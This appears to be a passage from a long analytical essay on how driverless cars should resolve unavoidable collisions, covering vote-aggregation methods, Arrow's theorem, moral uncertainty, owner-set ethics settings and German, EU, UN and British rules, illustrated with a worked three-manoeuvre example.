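Who answers also matters. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population in which 70% are elderly and a majority votes to save the elderly. Suppose a town polls 100 residents, five of whom cycle, on whether cars may swerve towards a cyclist to save pedestrians. If the other 95 vote in favour, they are voting to move a danger from themselves onto the five cyclists. Swerving might still be right, because it lowers the total risk from 0.40 to 0.30, but the 95 votes do not strengthen that argument.

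## Turning conflicting moral views into one policy

Surveys can show how far people disagree, but a car in an emergency can make only one manoeuvre, so someone has to turn many conflicting views into a single policy. Democracies usually do this by voting, and researchers have tried to build voting into driverless cars.

### A vote among models of voters

A car cannot consult the public in the half second before a collision. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, therefore let computer models of the voters vote instead. Their system uses data from the Moral Machine and works in four steps:

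1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. The researchers had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people.
2. Learn a model of each voter. A list of 23 numbers, *x*, describes each outcome, including how many people of each type would die and whether they were crossing legally. The voter's model is a list of weights, *β*, one for each number.
3. Average everybody's weights into a single list.
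4. In an emergency, use the averaged weights to score each outcome still open to the car, and pick the highest.

In step 2, the software chooses the weights that best explain the voter's answers, on the assumption that she prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* with probability

$$P(x \succ z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. If two outcomes score almost the same, the model predicts that she is about equally likely to choose either. Noothigattu and colleagues meant step 4 as a last resort, for when there is no technical solution and the law doesn't settle the matter.

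The averaged model's reported accuracy is 98.2% when the car has two options and 95.1% when it has ten. Accuracy here means how often the model picks the same option as a Borda count among the separate models. In a Borda count, each voter's last choice gets no points, the next one up gets one point, and so on. The high agreement shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the winning option was morally right or that the models matched the people behind them. Each person made only about 14 choices, too few to determine 23 weights. In a simulation with ten weights, 30 choices per voter led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices did so 92.4% of the time.

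Noothigattu and colleagues also concede that the data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm. In the three-way example, the system could compare two pedestrians with one cyclist, but not a risk of 0.20 with a risk of 0.30.

The method may suit small, well-informed groups better. Some of the same researchers used it to help a Pittsburgh charity distribute donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted roughly 90% of their choices.

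### When majorities go round in a circle

Voting has a more basic difficulty that better data would not remove. Suppose the voters in the three-way example fall into three groups. One wants to minimise total harm, one follows maximin, and one wants to minimise harm without endangering the cyclist.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm minimisation | B: swerve towards the cyclist | C: swerve into the lorry | A: brake in lane |
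| Maximin | A | B | C |
| Constraint | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer manoeuvre A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever manoeuvre the car takes, a majority would have preferred another. Condorcet, who worked out when majorities are reliable, also discovered these cycles.

The majorities can still form a cycle when the groups differ in size. If 40% of voters minimise harm, 35% follow maximin and 25% accept the constraint, B still beats C, C beats A and A beats B, so the result depends on the voting procedure. A Borda count among 100 such voters gives B 115 points, A 95 and C 90, so the car swerves towards the cyclist. In a runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first choices, its supporters move to A, and A beats B by 60 votes to 40. If a committee votes on two manoeuvres at a time and keeps the winner, the manoeuvre it leaves until last always wins,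 so the chair can get any result by choosing the order.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered methods that combine the rankings of two or more voters into one collective ranking of at least three options, without cycles. He wanted such a method to meet four conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it works whatever rankings the voters submit.
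- **Unanimity:** if every voter ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two against each other.
- **No dictator:** there is no single voter whose preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four conditions. The Borda count breaks the independence condition. B won among the 100 voters when all three manoeuvres were available. If the lorry drives away and option C is no longer possible, A beats B by 60 to 40, although no voter has changed their ranking of A and B. This matters for a car that keeps replanning, because options disappear as it gets closer. A car using a Borda count might start to swerve and then abandon the manoeuvre because it had lost an option it was never going to take.

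The theorem does not show that collective decisions are meaningless, though people sometimes read it that way. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. Majorities also cannot cycle if voters' opinions are similar enough in structure. The economist Duncan Black showed this for voters who place the options along one line and like each option less the further it is from their own ideal point. For example, an odd number of such voters would produce no cycle if they all judged manoeuvres only by how much risk each puts on the passenger. The theorem also leaves open whether one manoeuvre is morally best, because it concerns methods of combining rankings, not whether voters' beliefs are true.

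It also does not apply to methods that use more information than rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues average numerical scores, which cannot produce a circular ranking, but the size of each voter's numbers then affects the result. Because their model assumes the same amount of randomness in everyone, a voter whose answers follow a strict pattern gets larger weights than one who hesitates, and so has more influence on the average. Somebody who thinks hesitation about killing is a sign of good judgement may not want it to reduce a voter's influence.

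### What averaging does to a minority

Averaging also gives minorities less influence than their numbers suggest. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied the simplest case, a majority and a minority, each with uniform views. They treated each group's weights as an arrow and measured disagreement by the angle between the arrows. If the dilemmas are spread evenly across all directions, groups whose arrows are θ degrees apart disagree on a fraction θ/180 of them.

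Suppose the minority is 30% of the population. If the two arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree in half of all dilemmas, and the averaged policy matches the minority's choice in about 26% of those. At 150 degrees, they disagree in five out of six dilemmas, and the policy matches the minority's choice in only about 13% of those. The minority therefore has less influence as the disagreement grows, which is when it most needs protection.

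These results assume that people report their views honestly. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always exaggerate just enough to cancel the minority's influence, whatever the minority reports. Whenever the two sides reach a point where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Sometimes they never reach one, because the groups are nearly equal in size and almost completely opposed. Moral Machine users had little reason to exaggerate, since no car was going to follow their answers, but people voting on a real driving policy would have a reason to.

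One way to stop this is to pick one person at random and follow her preferences. Nobody then gains by lying, and a 30% minority gets its way 30% of the time. But a single draw for the whole fleet would let one person set the policy for every car, and she might want cars to spare the rich. A fresh draw for each emergency would make the car's behaviour unpredictable. Feffer and colleagues also consider taking the median of each weight instead of the average. Under that rule, no single voter can gain by lying, but if voters form two groups, each with uniform preferences, the majority always wins, even when everyone is honest. They suggest combining votes with discussion, so that people might change their views before their votes are counted.

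### Deciding under moral uncertainty

A regulator who sets the policy alone avoids the voting cycle, but she may not know which moral theory is correct, even if she knows all the facts. This is called moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord ask what someone in this position should do. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim had already applied the question to driverless cars in 2017.

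Suppose the regulator is 70% confident in harm minimisation and 30% confident in a theory that also counts expected deaths but adds a penalty *k* for steering at someone who was not part of the danger. The penalty is measured in deaths, so *k* = 1 adds the equivalent of one death to the expected deaths from swerving towards the cyclist.

The simplest policy is to follow the theory she thinks is most likely. She then picks B, as harm minimisation requires, and ignores her doubts, however terrible B would be if the other theory were true. Her choice also depends on how she counts theories. Harm minimisation comes in versions that weigh injuries differently. If she splits her 70% equally between three of them, each gets about 23%, and the constraint theory becomes the most likely at 30%. She would then switch from B to C, even though she is still 70% confident in harm minimisation overall.

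Bhargava and Kim prefer an approach that takes every theory into account, weighted by how likely it is to be true. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports an option. If *cr* is her confidence in each theory *T*, the expected choiceworthiness of a manoeuvre *m* is

$$EC(m) = \sum_i cr(T_i)\, CW_i(m)$$

In the example it is easier to work with costs, where lower is better. A costs 0.40 and C costs 0.35 under both theories. B costs 0.30 under harm minimisation and 0.30 + *k* under the other theory, so its expected cost is

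$$0.7 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times (0.30 + k) = 0.30 + 0.3k$$

B remains the best choice only while *k* is below about 0.17 (0.3*k* < 0.05). Above that, the car should swerve into the lorry. Anyone who thinks steering at the cyclist is a serious wrong will probably put *k* well above 0.17, so even a regulator who mostly believes in harm minimisation may have reason to rule out B.

There is no agreed method for setting *k*, however, because it compares the scales of two different theories. A person can believe it is wrong to steer at a bystander without having any view about how many deaths would be equally bad. She can't get the number from the theory she half believes, which doesn't include one, or from harm minimisation, which doesn't treat steering at a bystander as wrong in itself.

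One proposal is to rescale each theory's scores so that its best available option gets 0 and its worst gets 1. Harm minimisation then gives B a score of 0, C a score of 0.5 and A a score of 1. If *k* is above 0.10, the constraint theory gives C a score of 0 and B a score of 1. Weighting these scores by confidence in each theory gives B 0.30 and C 0.35, so the car swerves towards the cyclist no matter how large *k* is.

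But suppose the car could also carry on without braking, giving each pedestrian a 0.90 risk of death. Nobody would choose this option, but including it widens the range of both scales. With *k* = 1, the cost of B becomes 0.20 and C's becomes 0.02, so C wins. The Borda count had the same kind of problem, since removing a losing option changed the winner. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord favour equalising the variance of each theory's scores rather than their range. That is less sensitive to one extreme option, but someone still has to decide which options to include.

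Very large penalties are also a problem because they can let the most extreme theory determine what the car does, even if the regulator considers that theory almost certainly false. If she gives the constraint theory only a 1% chance of being true, a *k* above 5 still rules out B. If the theory forbids steering at bystanders absolutely, so that *k* is infinite, any probability above zero rules out B.

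Calculating expected choiceworthiness is still useful because it shows which assumptions could change a decision. A regulator who learns that B is best only for *k* below 0.17 knows she has to argue about whether *k* is that low. But the calculation cannot settle a dispute between regulators, because 0.3 is only one person's level of confidence. A colleague whose confidence is 0.1 would accept B up to *k* = 0.5, and the two would need some procedure for combining their views.

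### Learning a policy from human judgements

Engineers could train software on people's judgements about particular cases instead of writing down a moral theory. Chatbot companies do something similar, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to collisions in which braking is not enough and the car must hold its course, swerve left or swerve right.

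They wrote 200 such scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Two raters, recruited from a general student population and with no training in ethics, compared pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. From these choices the software learned a reward function *R*, on the assumption that a rater prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* with probability

$$P(x \succ z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x) - R(z))}}$$

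The software then learned a policy that scores well on a mixture of this reward, weighted 0.7, and a hand-written safety reward, weighted 0.3.

Mbrice and colleagues tested the policy against a rulebook that always picks the manoeuvre with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The policy agreed with the rulebook in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When they removed the human feedback and trained the software directly on a hand-written reward, agreement peaked at 90.3%, though they do not say whether this peak was on the same 40 scenarios. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the policy faithfully learned this preference.

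The results do not support that conclusion very well. Swerving left was the casualty-minimising choice in 100 of the 200 scenarios, but the trained policy never swerved left. A car that always swerved left would have agreed with the rulebook more often than the trained policy did. If the raters had simply disliked steering at people, the policy should also have avoided swerving right, but it did swerve right. Something may have gone wrong in the training, since Mbrice and colleagues report that the learned reward overfitted to noise in the raters' choices.

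A policy trained on two raters could reveal little about human morality, even if the training were perfect. Even if both raters did prefer self-sacrifice, most people might not. If only 22% of people preferred it, two randomly chosen raters would still both prefer it about one time in twenty. Mbrice and colleagues accept this limit and say that the finding is about these two people.

They also trained the software on what they call a Kantian framework, and it reliably learned the correct action. But that action was to hold course in all 200 scenarios, so a program that held course regardless of its input would also have scored 100%. They rightly present this result as a control that shows only that the training software worked. The result is also a poor test of Kant's ethics, because his ban on using people merely as means does not rule out a swerve that happens to hit somebody.

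Adding more raters would fix the small sample, but the 42.5% accuracy figure would still mean little until someone chose whether the rulebook or the raters' judgements are the right standard. If the rulebook is the standard, engineers can train on it directly and do not need raters, whereas if the raters' judgements are the standard, disagreeing with the rulebook is not a failure. If thousands of raters disagree with each other, the software will combine their answers in much the same way as Noothigattu and colleagues did.

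### Weighing public opinion against moral theory

A regulator could try to use both public opinion and moral theory. John Rawls described how one person might reconcile her judgements about particular cases with general principles. Where the two conflict, she revises whichever seems less secure, until they fit together. Rawls called the result a reflective equilibrium.

The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane extended the idea to public policy in 2021, under the name "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". As Hölzer explains, researchers collect public preferences and "launder" them by removing those that come from bias or badly designed questions. They also select moral theories that have survived decades of criticism. The more a policy agrees with both the laundered preferences and the theories, the more support it has.

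This method settles some questions easily. Most people want cars to ignore social status, and hardly any serious theory would let a car prefer a doctor to a homeless person. For questions it leaves open, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair propose human rights as a tie-breaker. They give the example of age, which divides both the public and the theories. A utilitarian may favour the young because they have more years to live, whereas a Kantian rejects any distinction based on personal features. Human rights law in most jurisdictions forbids age discrimination, so the car should ignore age.

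Hölzer finds the proposal promising but sees several gaps in it. The main one is that Paulo and Kirchmair hardly explain how to balance opinion against theory. In Rawls's version, people revise their judgements and principles in light of each other. Paulo and Kirchmair instead seem to add opinion and theory together, so the result depends on the weight given to each. Suppose 70% of the public and one theory in three support policy X, while 45% of the public and two theories in three support policy Y. Policy X wins only if public opinion gets more than about 57% of the total weight, and neither the public nor the theories can determine that weight.

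Human rights are also limited as a tie-breaker because, as Hölzer points out, they may rule out some policies without identifying a single best one. In the three-way example, the ban on discrimination does not help because no manoeuvre depends on anyone's age, sex or status, and the right to life protects all four people. Hölzer also asks whether human rights are a separate consideration, since a Kantian would already reject age discrimination for moral reasons. This objection is weaker because a law that many countries have signed gives a regulator something to rely on when the moral argument for it remains disputed, even if the law and the moral principle require the same thing.

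Paulo and Kirchmair end with a list of rules that includes reducing risk, saving the greater number, respecting traffic rules and interfering as little as possible. Hölzer argues that braking satisfies the list best, because leaving the lane adds uncertainty. That may be true of many real emergencies, but in the three-way example braking has the highest expected number of deaths, at 0.40. Reducing risk therefore favours B, while respecting traffic rules and not interfering favour A. A regulator can use the list to see what to consider, but she still has to decide which rule takes priority when they conflict.

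### Letting owners choose

If no public procedure gives a clear answer, a manufacturer might leave the choice to its customers. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor (2017) proposed an "ethical knob" with settings ranging from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial, to egoistic, which favours those in the car. This allows for moral disagreement and resembles driving today, since human drivers decide for themselves whether to risk their lives for a stranger.

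Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller (2017) replied that everyone would be better off with one mandatory setting, because free choice creates a prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose each person spends part of the week in a driverless car and part on foot. The table gives invented figures for one woman's yearly risk of death, per million.

| Her car's setting | Everyone else's cars minimise harm | Everyone else's cars protect their passengers |
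|---|---|---|
| Minimises harm | 10 | 16 |
| Protects its passenger | 8 | 14 |

Whatever other people do, she lowers her own risk by 2 if she sets her car to protect her. Everybody else has the same reason to choose self-protection. If they all do, each faces a risk of 14, rather than the 10 they would face if they all chose to minimise harm. A law requiring cars to minimise harm would therefore be in everyone's interest, even though nobody would choose that setting for herself.

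The argument depends on people spending their time in similar ways. For a woman who travels almost everywhere by car, other people's selfish settings might add only 1 to her risk. Her risk would then be 9 if everyone chose selfishly and 10 under the mandatory setting, so she would have a reason to vote against the law. The argument also compares only one mandatory setting with free choice, so it gives no reason to prefer harm minimisation to maximin or to a rule that protects bystanders.

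A stronger objection to the knob is that the person who sets it does not bear all the consequences. A passenger may take risks with her own life, but a selfish setting shifts danger onto pedestrians who never agreed to it. Charging higher insurance premiums for selfish settings would discourage people from choosing them, but then a rich passenger could pay to put other people at greater risk. A robotaxi company would also have to decide whether each customer should set the knob before a ten-minute ride.

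*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the choice as a trilemma between personal settings, a mandatory setting and no settings, and defends the last. Even if a manufacturer offers no settings and writes no special rules for choosing victims, the car's planner still scores manoeuvres, and in an unavoidable collision its choice will favour somebody. Without a deliberate policy, the weights that engineers chose for ordinary driving will determine who that is.

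### Whether the question is political

In *Never Mind the Trolley*, Himmelreich (2018) argues that trolley cases are the wrong kind of question for driving policy because they are about what one individual ought to do. A driving policy applies to a whole society whose members disagree about morality, so they need a political compromise that most of them can accept. A moral argument will not provide one because many people will reject its premises.

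Keeling replies that moral arguments and public acceptance are compatible. Laws against theft and murder rest partly on moral reasons, and nearly everyone accepts them. He agrees that a driving policy needs broad acceptance, but denies that this is enough. If it were, people's preferences alone would determine the right policy, even in a society that wanted its cars to aim at an unpopular minority. Keeling is right, though Himmelreich can still say that acceptance is one requirement among others.

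Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, push the political view further. They think morality is about "what shall I do?", given other people's interests, and politics is about "what shall we do?", given a community's goals. A passenger who is late for a meeting faces a moral question when she decides whether to pay to switch off a safety feature, but whether the law should let anyone do so is a political question. In their view, legislators who regulate cars should treat citizens' moral opinions as facts about their society, and ask which rules best serve the community's general goals, such as safety and freedom.

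On this view, emergencies are as political as everyday driving. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues want one set of rules for all driverless cars in a territory, rather than a separate code of ethics for each company's fleet. They compare letting owners choose their cars' settings to letting drivers choose their own speed limits, which most countries do not allow. As an example of a political argument, they suggest a parliament might give pedestrians priority because they are the weaker party. They say this would not favour one part of society over another, since everyone walks on some days and rides on others.

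That last step is too quick, because some people ride far more than they walk. The larger difficulty is finding out what a community's ends are and how it ranks them. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues treat this as mainly an empirical question and leave it open. But citizens rank safety, freedom and the protection of bystanders differently, so combining their rankings leads back to Arrow's problem. If three parties in a parliament hold the three rankings of A, B and C, and none has a majority, calling the question political does not settle which vote the speaker should take first.

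The theory also implies that different countries may rightly have different policies. A country that values individual freedom far above safety could permit settings that its neighbours forbid. The country-specific versions that Hölzer asked about need not be hard to engineer, since a car crossing from France into Britain already has to change sides of the road and could load a different cost function at the same time. They are harder to justify morally. If one country's law forbade cars to steer at cyclists and its neighbour's allowed it, a cyclist would lose that protection on crossing the border. Small differences in how cars weigh delay against risk are tolerable, but differences in a right that protects someone's life are much harder to accept. For such a right, a minimum standard for all countries, of the kind human rights law tries to provide, makes more sense than a separate choice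 for each.

Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, look for a way to respect moral disagreement without reducing it to preferences. They start from what Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the fact that free societies contain many reasonable but incompatible religions and philosophies. Rawls's answer was public reason, which requires lawmakers to justify important laws with reasons that citizens of different outlooks could accept. A legislator could defend a collision policy by appealing to the number of deaths or to everybody's interest in not becoming a target, but not by appealing to one religion's teaching about fate. The two acceptable reasons favour different manoeuvres in the three-way example, so public reason rules out some arguments but does not settle the dispute.

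A political decision settles who has the authority to choose, which a philosophical argument cannot do. Even a manufacturer that had discovered the correct moral theory would lack that authority. A legislature has it only if cyclists, pedestrians and passengers can all vote for its members and challenge its laws in court. It may choose the wrong policy, and a majority may neglect cyclists. But it has to choose in public, it can hear evidence first, and it can change the law when crash records or voters' opinions change.

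## Writing a rule that a car can follow and a regulator can check

In June 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, set up by the transport ministry, published twenty rules. Cars must be programmed to accept damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to people. The commission thought a choice between one life and another depends too much on the situation to be standardised. It banned distinctions by personal features such as age or sex, and it banned offsetting victims, which means justifying some people's deaths by the lives saved. It said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

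In the three-way example, this last rule forbids swerving towards the cyclist (B) if she counts as uninvolved. She may not count as uninvolved, because she is travelling too, and the commission may have meant people with no part in the traffic, such as someone sitting outside a café.

The choice between braking (A) and hitting the lorry (C) is no clearer. The ban on offsetting suggests that the software must not weigh two pedestrians against one passenger, while general programming to reduce injuries would lead to C. The commission answered that a policy may aim at fewer injuries if it lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who the victims will be. But engineers do all of a car's programming at that stage, so it is hard to see which calculations the ban still excludes.

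In 2021 the German parliament put some of these ideas into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. Hölzer lists the section's three requirements for a car's accident-avoidance system. Engineers must design the system to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must put human life above everything else. If every option endangers someone's life, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

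Under the second requirement, the damage to the lorry is unimportant, and the third has no effect because nobody's age or sex is in the data. That leaves only the duty to reduce harm, which favours B, with 0.30 expected deaths, if harm means total harm. The section does not repeat the commission's protection for uninvolved people, but a lawyer could cite the 2006 ruling on hijacked airliners to argue that the constitution protects the cyclist anyway.

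### European and UN rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles that work in a fixed area, on a fixed route or in a car park. In an emergency, the vehicle must brake or steer to avoid foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to its occupants and other road users. As in Germany, it "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". Manufacturers must also consider how vulnerable each road user is, and may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above the lives of those outside.

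A manufacturer therefore cannot reject C just because the person at risk is its passenger. C is not compulsory, though, because giving outsiders equal weight is compatible with swerving towards the cyclist, and B has the lowest total risk. Vulnerability favours C, since the car protects its passenger. But the regulation contains no figure for how much vulnerability should count, and does not specify whether minimising risk means minimising the total or the highest individual risk.

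The ban on personal characteristics also leaves some cases unclear. It clearly covers age, but a helmet is something a person wears rather than a personal characteristic, so a planner that steered toward the better-protected motorcyclist might still comply. Crossing against a signal is something a person does, so the ban probably allows a planner to consider it.

UN Regulation 157 leads to a definite answer. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, where a human must be ready to take over, so it does not apply to driverless cars as such. Hölzer points out that the difference hardly matters in an emergency, because nobody can usefully take over a moment before impact. The basic duty, in the copy on the legal database Lexploria, is not to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". According to Hölzer, the car may swerve instead of braking only under three conditions:

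- Swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for the people in the car and for other road users.
- The car will not hit another vehicle or road user on its new path.
- No vehicle in the next lane has to brake so hard that its driver cannot manage it.

B fails the second condition because the cyclist is on the new path. C fails it too, because a parked lorry is a vehicle. That leaves A, despite its 0.40 expected deaths. The car can choose A without comparing anyone's chances of survival, which makes the rule easy to test. The first condition alone would have been ambiguous, since B is safer in total but much less safe for the cyclist.

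The newest rules are two texts that the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One of the two, Global Technical Regulation 26, has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start its own process for bringing such a text into national law, in whole or in part.

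Regulation 185, which is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) wrongly predicted in July that the regulation would be in force within about a month.

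The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the main clauses on collisions from the January draft of the technical regulation. The car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable the car "shall aim to mitigate its severity". In the three-way example, this most naturally means braking. The pedestrians caused the first collision by stepping out, and the car can reduce its severity by slowing down, whereas swerving would cause a new collision. Someone who favours B could reply that the least severe collision is the one with the fewest expected deaths, and the quoted words do not exclude that reading.

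A simpler rule is possible where cars are slow. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for cars that park themselves, with a top speed of 30 km/h. These cars must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path or crossing it. At 10 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about a metre. A manufacturer can therefore largely meet the requirement by choosing a low enough speed, but the same rule would stop traffic on a main road.

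### Britain's draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which they must consider when deciding whether a driverless car may use the roads. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) contains a draft with ten principles. Public consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026.

Principle 6 is the most relevant to unavoidable collisions. It requires cars to improve road safety for everyone, which includes minimising risk to occupants and other road users while "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". When risks arise, the car should "seek to minimise the potential for harm". Principle 6 and three other principles give conflicting guidance in the three-way example.

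| Draft principle | Manoeuvre it favours |
|---|---|
| 1: follow traffic law and the Highway Code | A, because B cuts across a lawful cyclist and C hits a parked vehicle |
| 5: behave predictably | A |
| 6: minimise the potential for harm | B, if harm means the total |
| 6: avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group | A or C, if swerving puts too much risk on cyclists |
| 7: take particular care of vulnerable road users | C |

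Ministers wrote the principles to help them approve vehicles, so it would be unfair to expect a ranking of victims. But a manufacturer seeking approval still has to program a response, and could cite a principle in support of any of the three manoeuvres.

"Disproportionate" also needs a baseline. Suppose cyclists' yearly risk of being killed by human drivers is 50 in a million. A driverless fleet that never swerves towards cyclists might cut that to 10, and one that sometimes does might cut it to 12. Both fleets make cyclists much safer than human drivers do, but the second raises their risk by a fifth compared with the first. The draft does not specify which comparison counts. Comparing possible driving policies protects a group better, because a comparison with human drivers would let a company use up some of the safety gain by steering danger towards cyclists.

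### The careful and competent driver

Under the Act, the principles as a whole must require driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UN drafters chose the same standard, worded as "competent and careful".

British law commissioners had considered two alternatives in 2022: a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, and the average driver. In the three-way example, a car could brake, hit the pedestrians and still meet the first standard, because they stepped out against the signal. The second standard applies to a whole fleet, so almost any emergency policy could meet it if the cars were safe enough the rest of the time.

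The answer is less clear for the standard of the careful and competent driver. Courts use this standard to judge human driving, and they would hardly blame a person for failing to compare risks of 0.20 and 0.30 in half a second. The standard is more useful for judging the minute before that choice. A careful driver slows down near a crossing where people are waiting, and principle 3 of the British draft likewise requires cars to predict hazards and respond early.

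The British government ran six workshops in three places to find out what people think of the phrase. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains that participants had time to learn about the subject and discuss trade-offs before they formed a view. They moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it requires better-than-average driving, but they also found it ambiguous. Most described it through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than through crash rates, and one suggested using the advanced driving test as the benchmark.

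Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard than careful and competent driving, because a computer does not get tired or drunk. The Department for Transport replied that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the international rules would delay cars that could save lives. Delay is a reasonable concern, but the lack of a definition is also a problem for the chosen standard, since the call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either.

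For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version of the standard, based on someone who drives well enough to enter training as a driving examiner. In discussions on UN guidance, Britain proposed that each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a manufacturer could compare its car with a model of a reference driver or with a list of behaviours. That makes the standard easier to inspect, but it lets each manufacturer choose its own version.

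### Law for human readers and law for code

Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025) object to this kind of drafting in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, Not to Humans*. A human driver told to "take care" can use experience to work out what that requires, and a court can decide later whether she took enough care. A planner that scores trajectories needs a number for every trade-off before the car goes on sale. If the law doesn't set those numbers, the manufacturer's engineers will, either directly or through the way they train a network. Private companies, rather than the public, then decide who bears risk.

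The European rules require the manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria for evaluating the remaining risk. Suppose two companies use the mixed rule, where the weight *w* determines how much the highest individual risk counts relative to the total risk. One sets *w* at 0.25, so its cars swerve towards the cyclist, while the other sets it at 0.75, so its cars brake. Both could certify that their cars minimise risk, ignore personal characteristics and give outsiders the same weight as passengers, even though whether the cyclist is in danger would depend on which company built the car.

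A law for code would contain the numbers. Here is an invented example. The car must brake in its lane unless another manoeuvre meets both of these conditions:

1. It at least halves the expected number of deaths.
2. It gives nobody whom braking would leave safe a risk of death above 0.01.

In the three-way example, B cuts expected deaths only from 0.40 to 0.30 and gives the cyclist a risk of 0.30, so it fails both conditions. C also fails both, so the car brakes. If ten pedestrians were in the road, each with a 0.20 risk, B would easily pass the first condition but still fail the second. A harm-minimiser would think that result wrong, but she could see the 0.01 limit in the law and campaign to change it.

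The regulator also has to decide whose estimates count. If the car's software wrongly puts the cyclist's risk at 0.008, the car will swerve and its own records will show that it obeyed the law. The regulator should therefore measure risk in its own simulations instead of using the planner's estimate. If the true risk is 0.01, 300 independent runs have about a 5% chance of producing no deaths. That result would therefore be fairly good evidence that the risk is below the limit, provided the simulation is realistic.

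Setting numerical limits in law has drawbacks. Engineers may meet a limit and ignore improvements beyond it, and parliaments are slow to update figures. Paulo and Kirchmair, whose book Hölzer reviews, want requirements clear enough to restrain companies' self-interest but loose enough to allow better technical solutions. Politicians may also dislike publishing the risk of death that a cyclist has to accept. But the car will act on some such figure even if nobody publishes it, and people can challenge a published figure more easily.

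Sidley notes that US federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, while the UN draft has no quantitative performance requirements. The firm thinks American regulators will almost certainly not adopt the UN text, though it may still influence them.

### Braking by default

Hölzer's rule of braking by default would be much simpler to write in code. He thinks swerving is legitimate only if the car can reliably estimate the extra risk and show that it is acceptable, because the results of a swerve are so uncertain. Current cars cannot do this well. He adds that most dilemmas on the road begin with someone breaking the law, and he questions weighing the lives of law-abiding people against the lives of those who created the danger.

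Hölzer discloses his job at Mercedes-Benz and states that the views are his own. A braking rule would suit a car manufacturer because it is cheap to test and never requires a car to steer the manufacturer's customer into a lorry. This possible conflict of interest is a good reason to check his argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

Uncertainty alone does not favour braking. If the cyclist's risk under B could be anything from 0.20 to 0.40, with an average of 0.30, B still has 0.30 expected deaths. Uncertainty favours braking only if the estimates for swerving are systematically too low, as they will be if the car has overlooked people beside the road. In the three-way example, the overlooked danger would have to exceed 0.10 expected deaths before braking became less harmful. That is plausible if the pavement is crowded but unlikely on an open road with a clear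 view.

The case for braking also depends on speed. The distance a car needs to stop grows roughly with the square of its speed, whereas the distance it needs to move sideways grows only in proportion to it. Take a car with a 0.2-second delay that brakes at 8 m/s², or uses half that grip to move 2 metres sideways, which takes one second. At speed *v*, in metres per second, it needs

$$d_{\text{brake}} = 0.2v + \frac{v^2}{16} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{steer}} = 0.2v + v$$

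| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6 m | 10 m |
| 50 km/h | 15 m | 17 m |
| 80 km/h | 35 m | 27 m |
| 100 km/h | 54 m | 33 m |
| 130 km/h | 89 m | 43 m |

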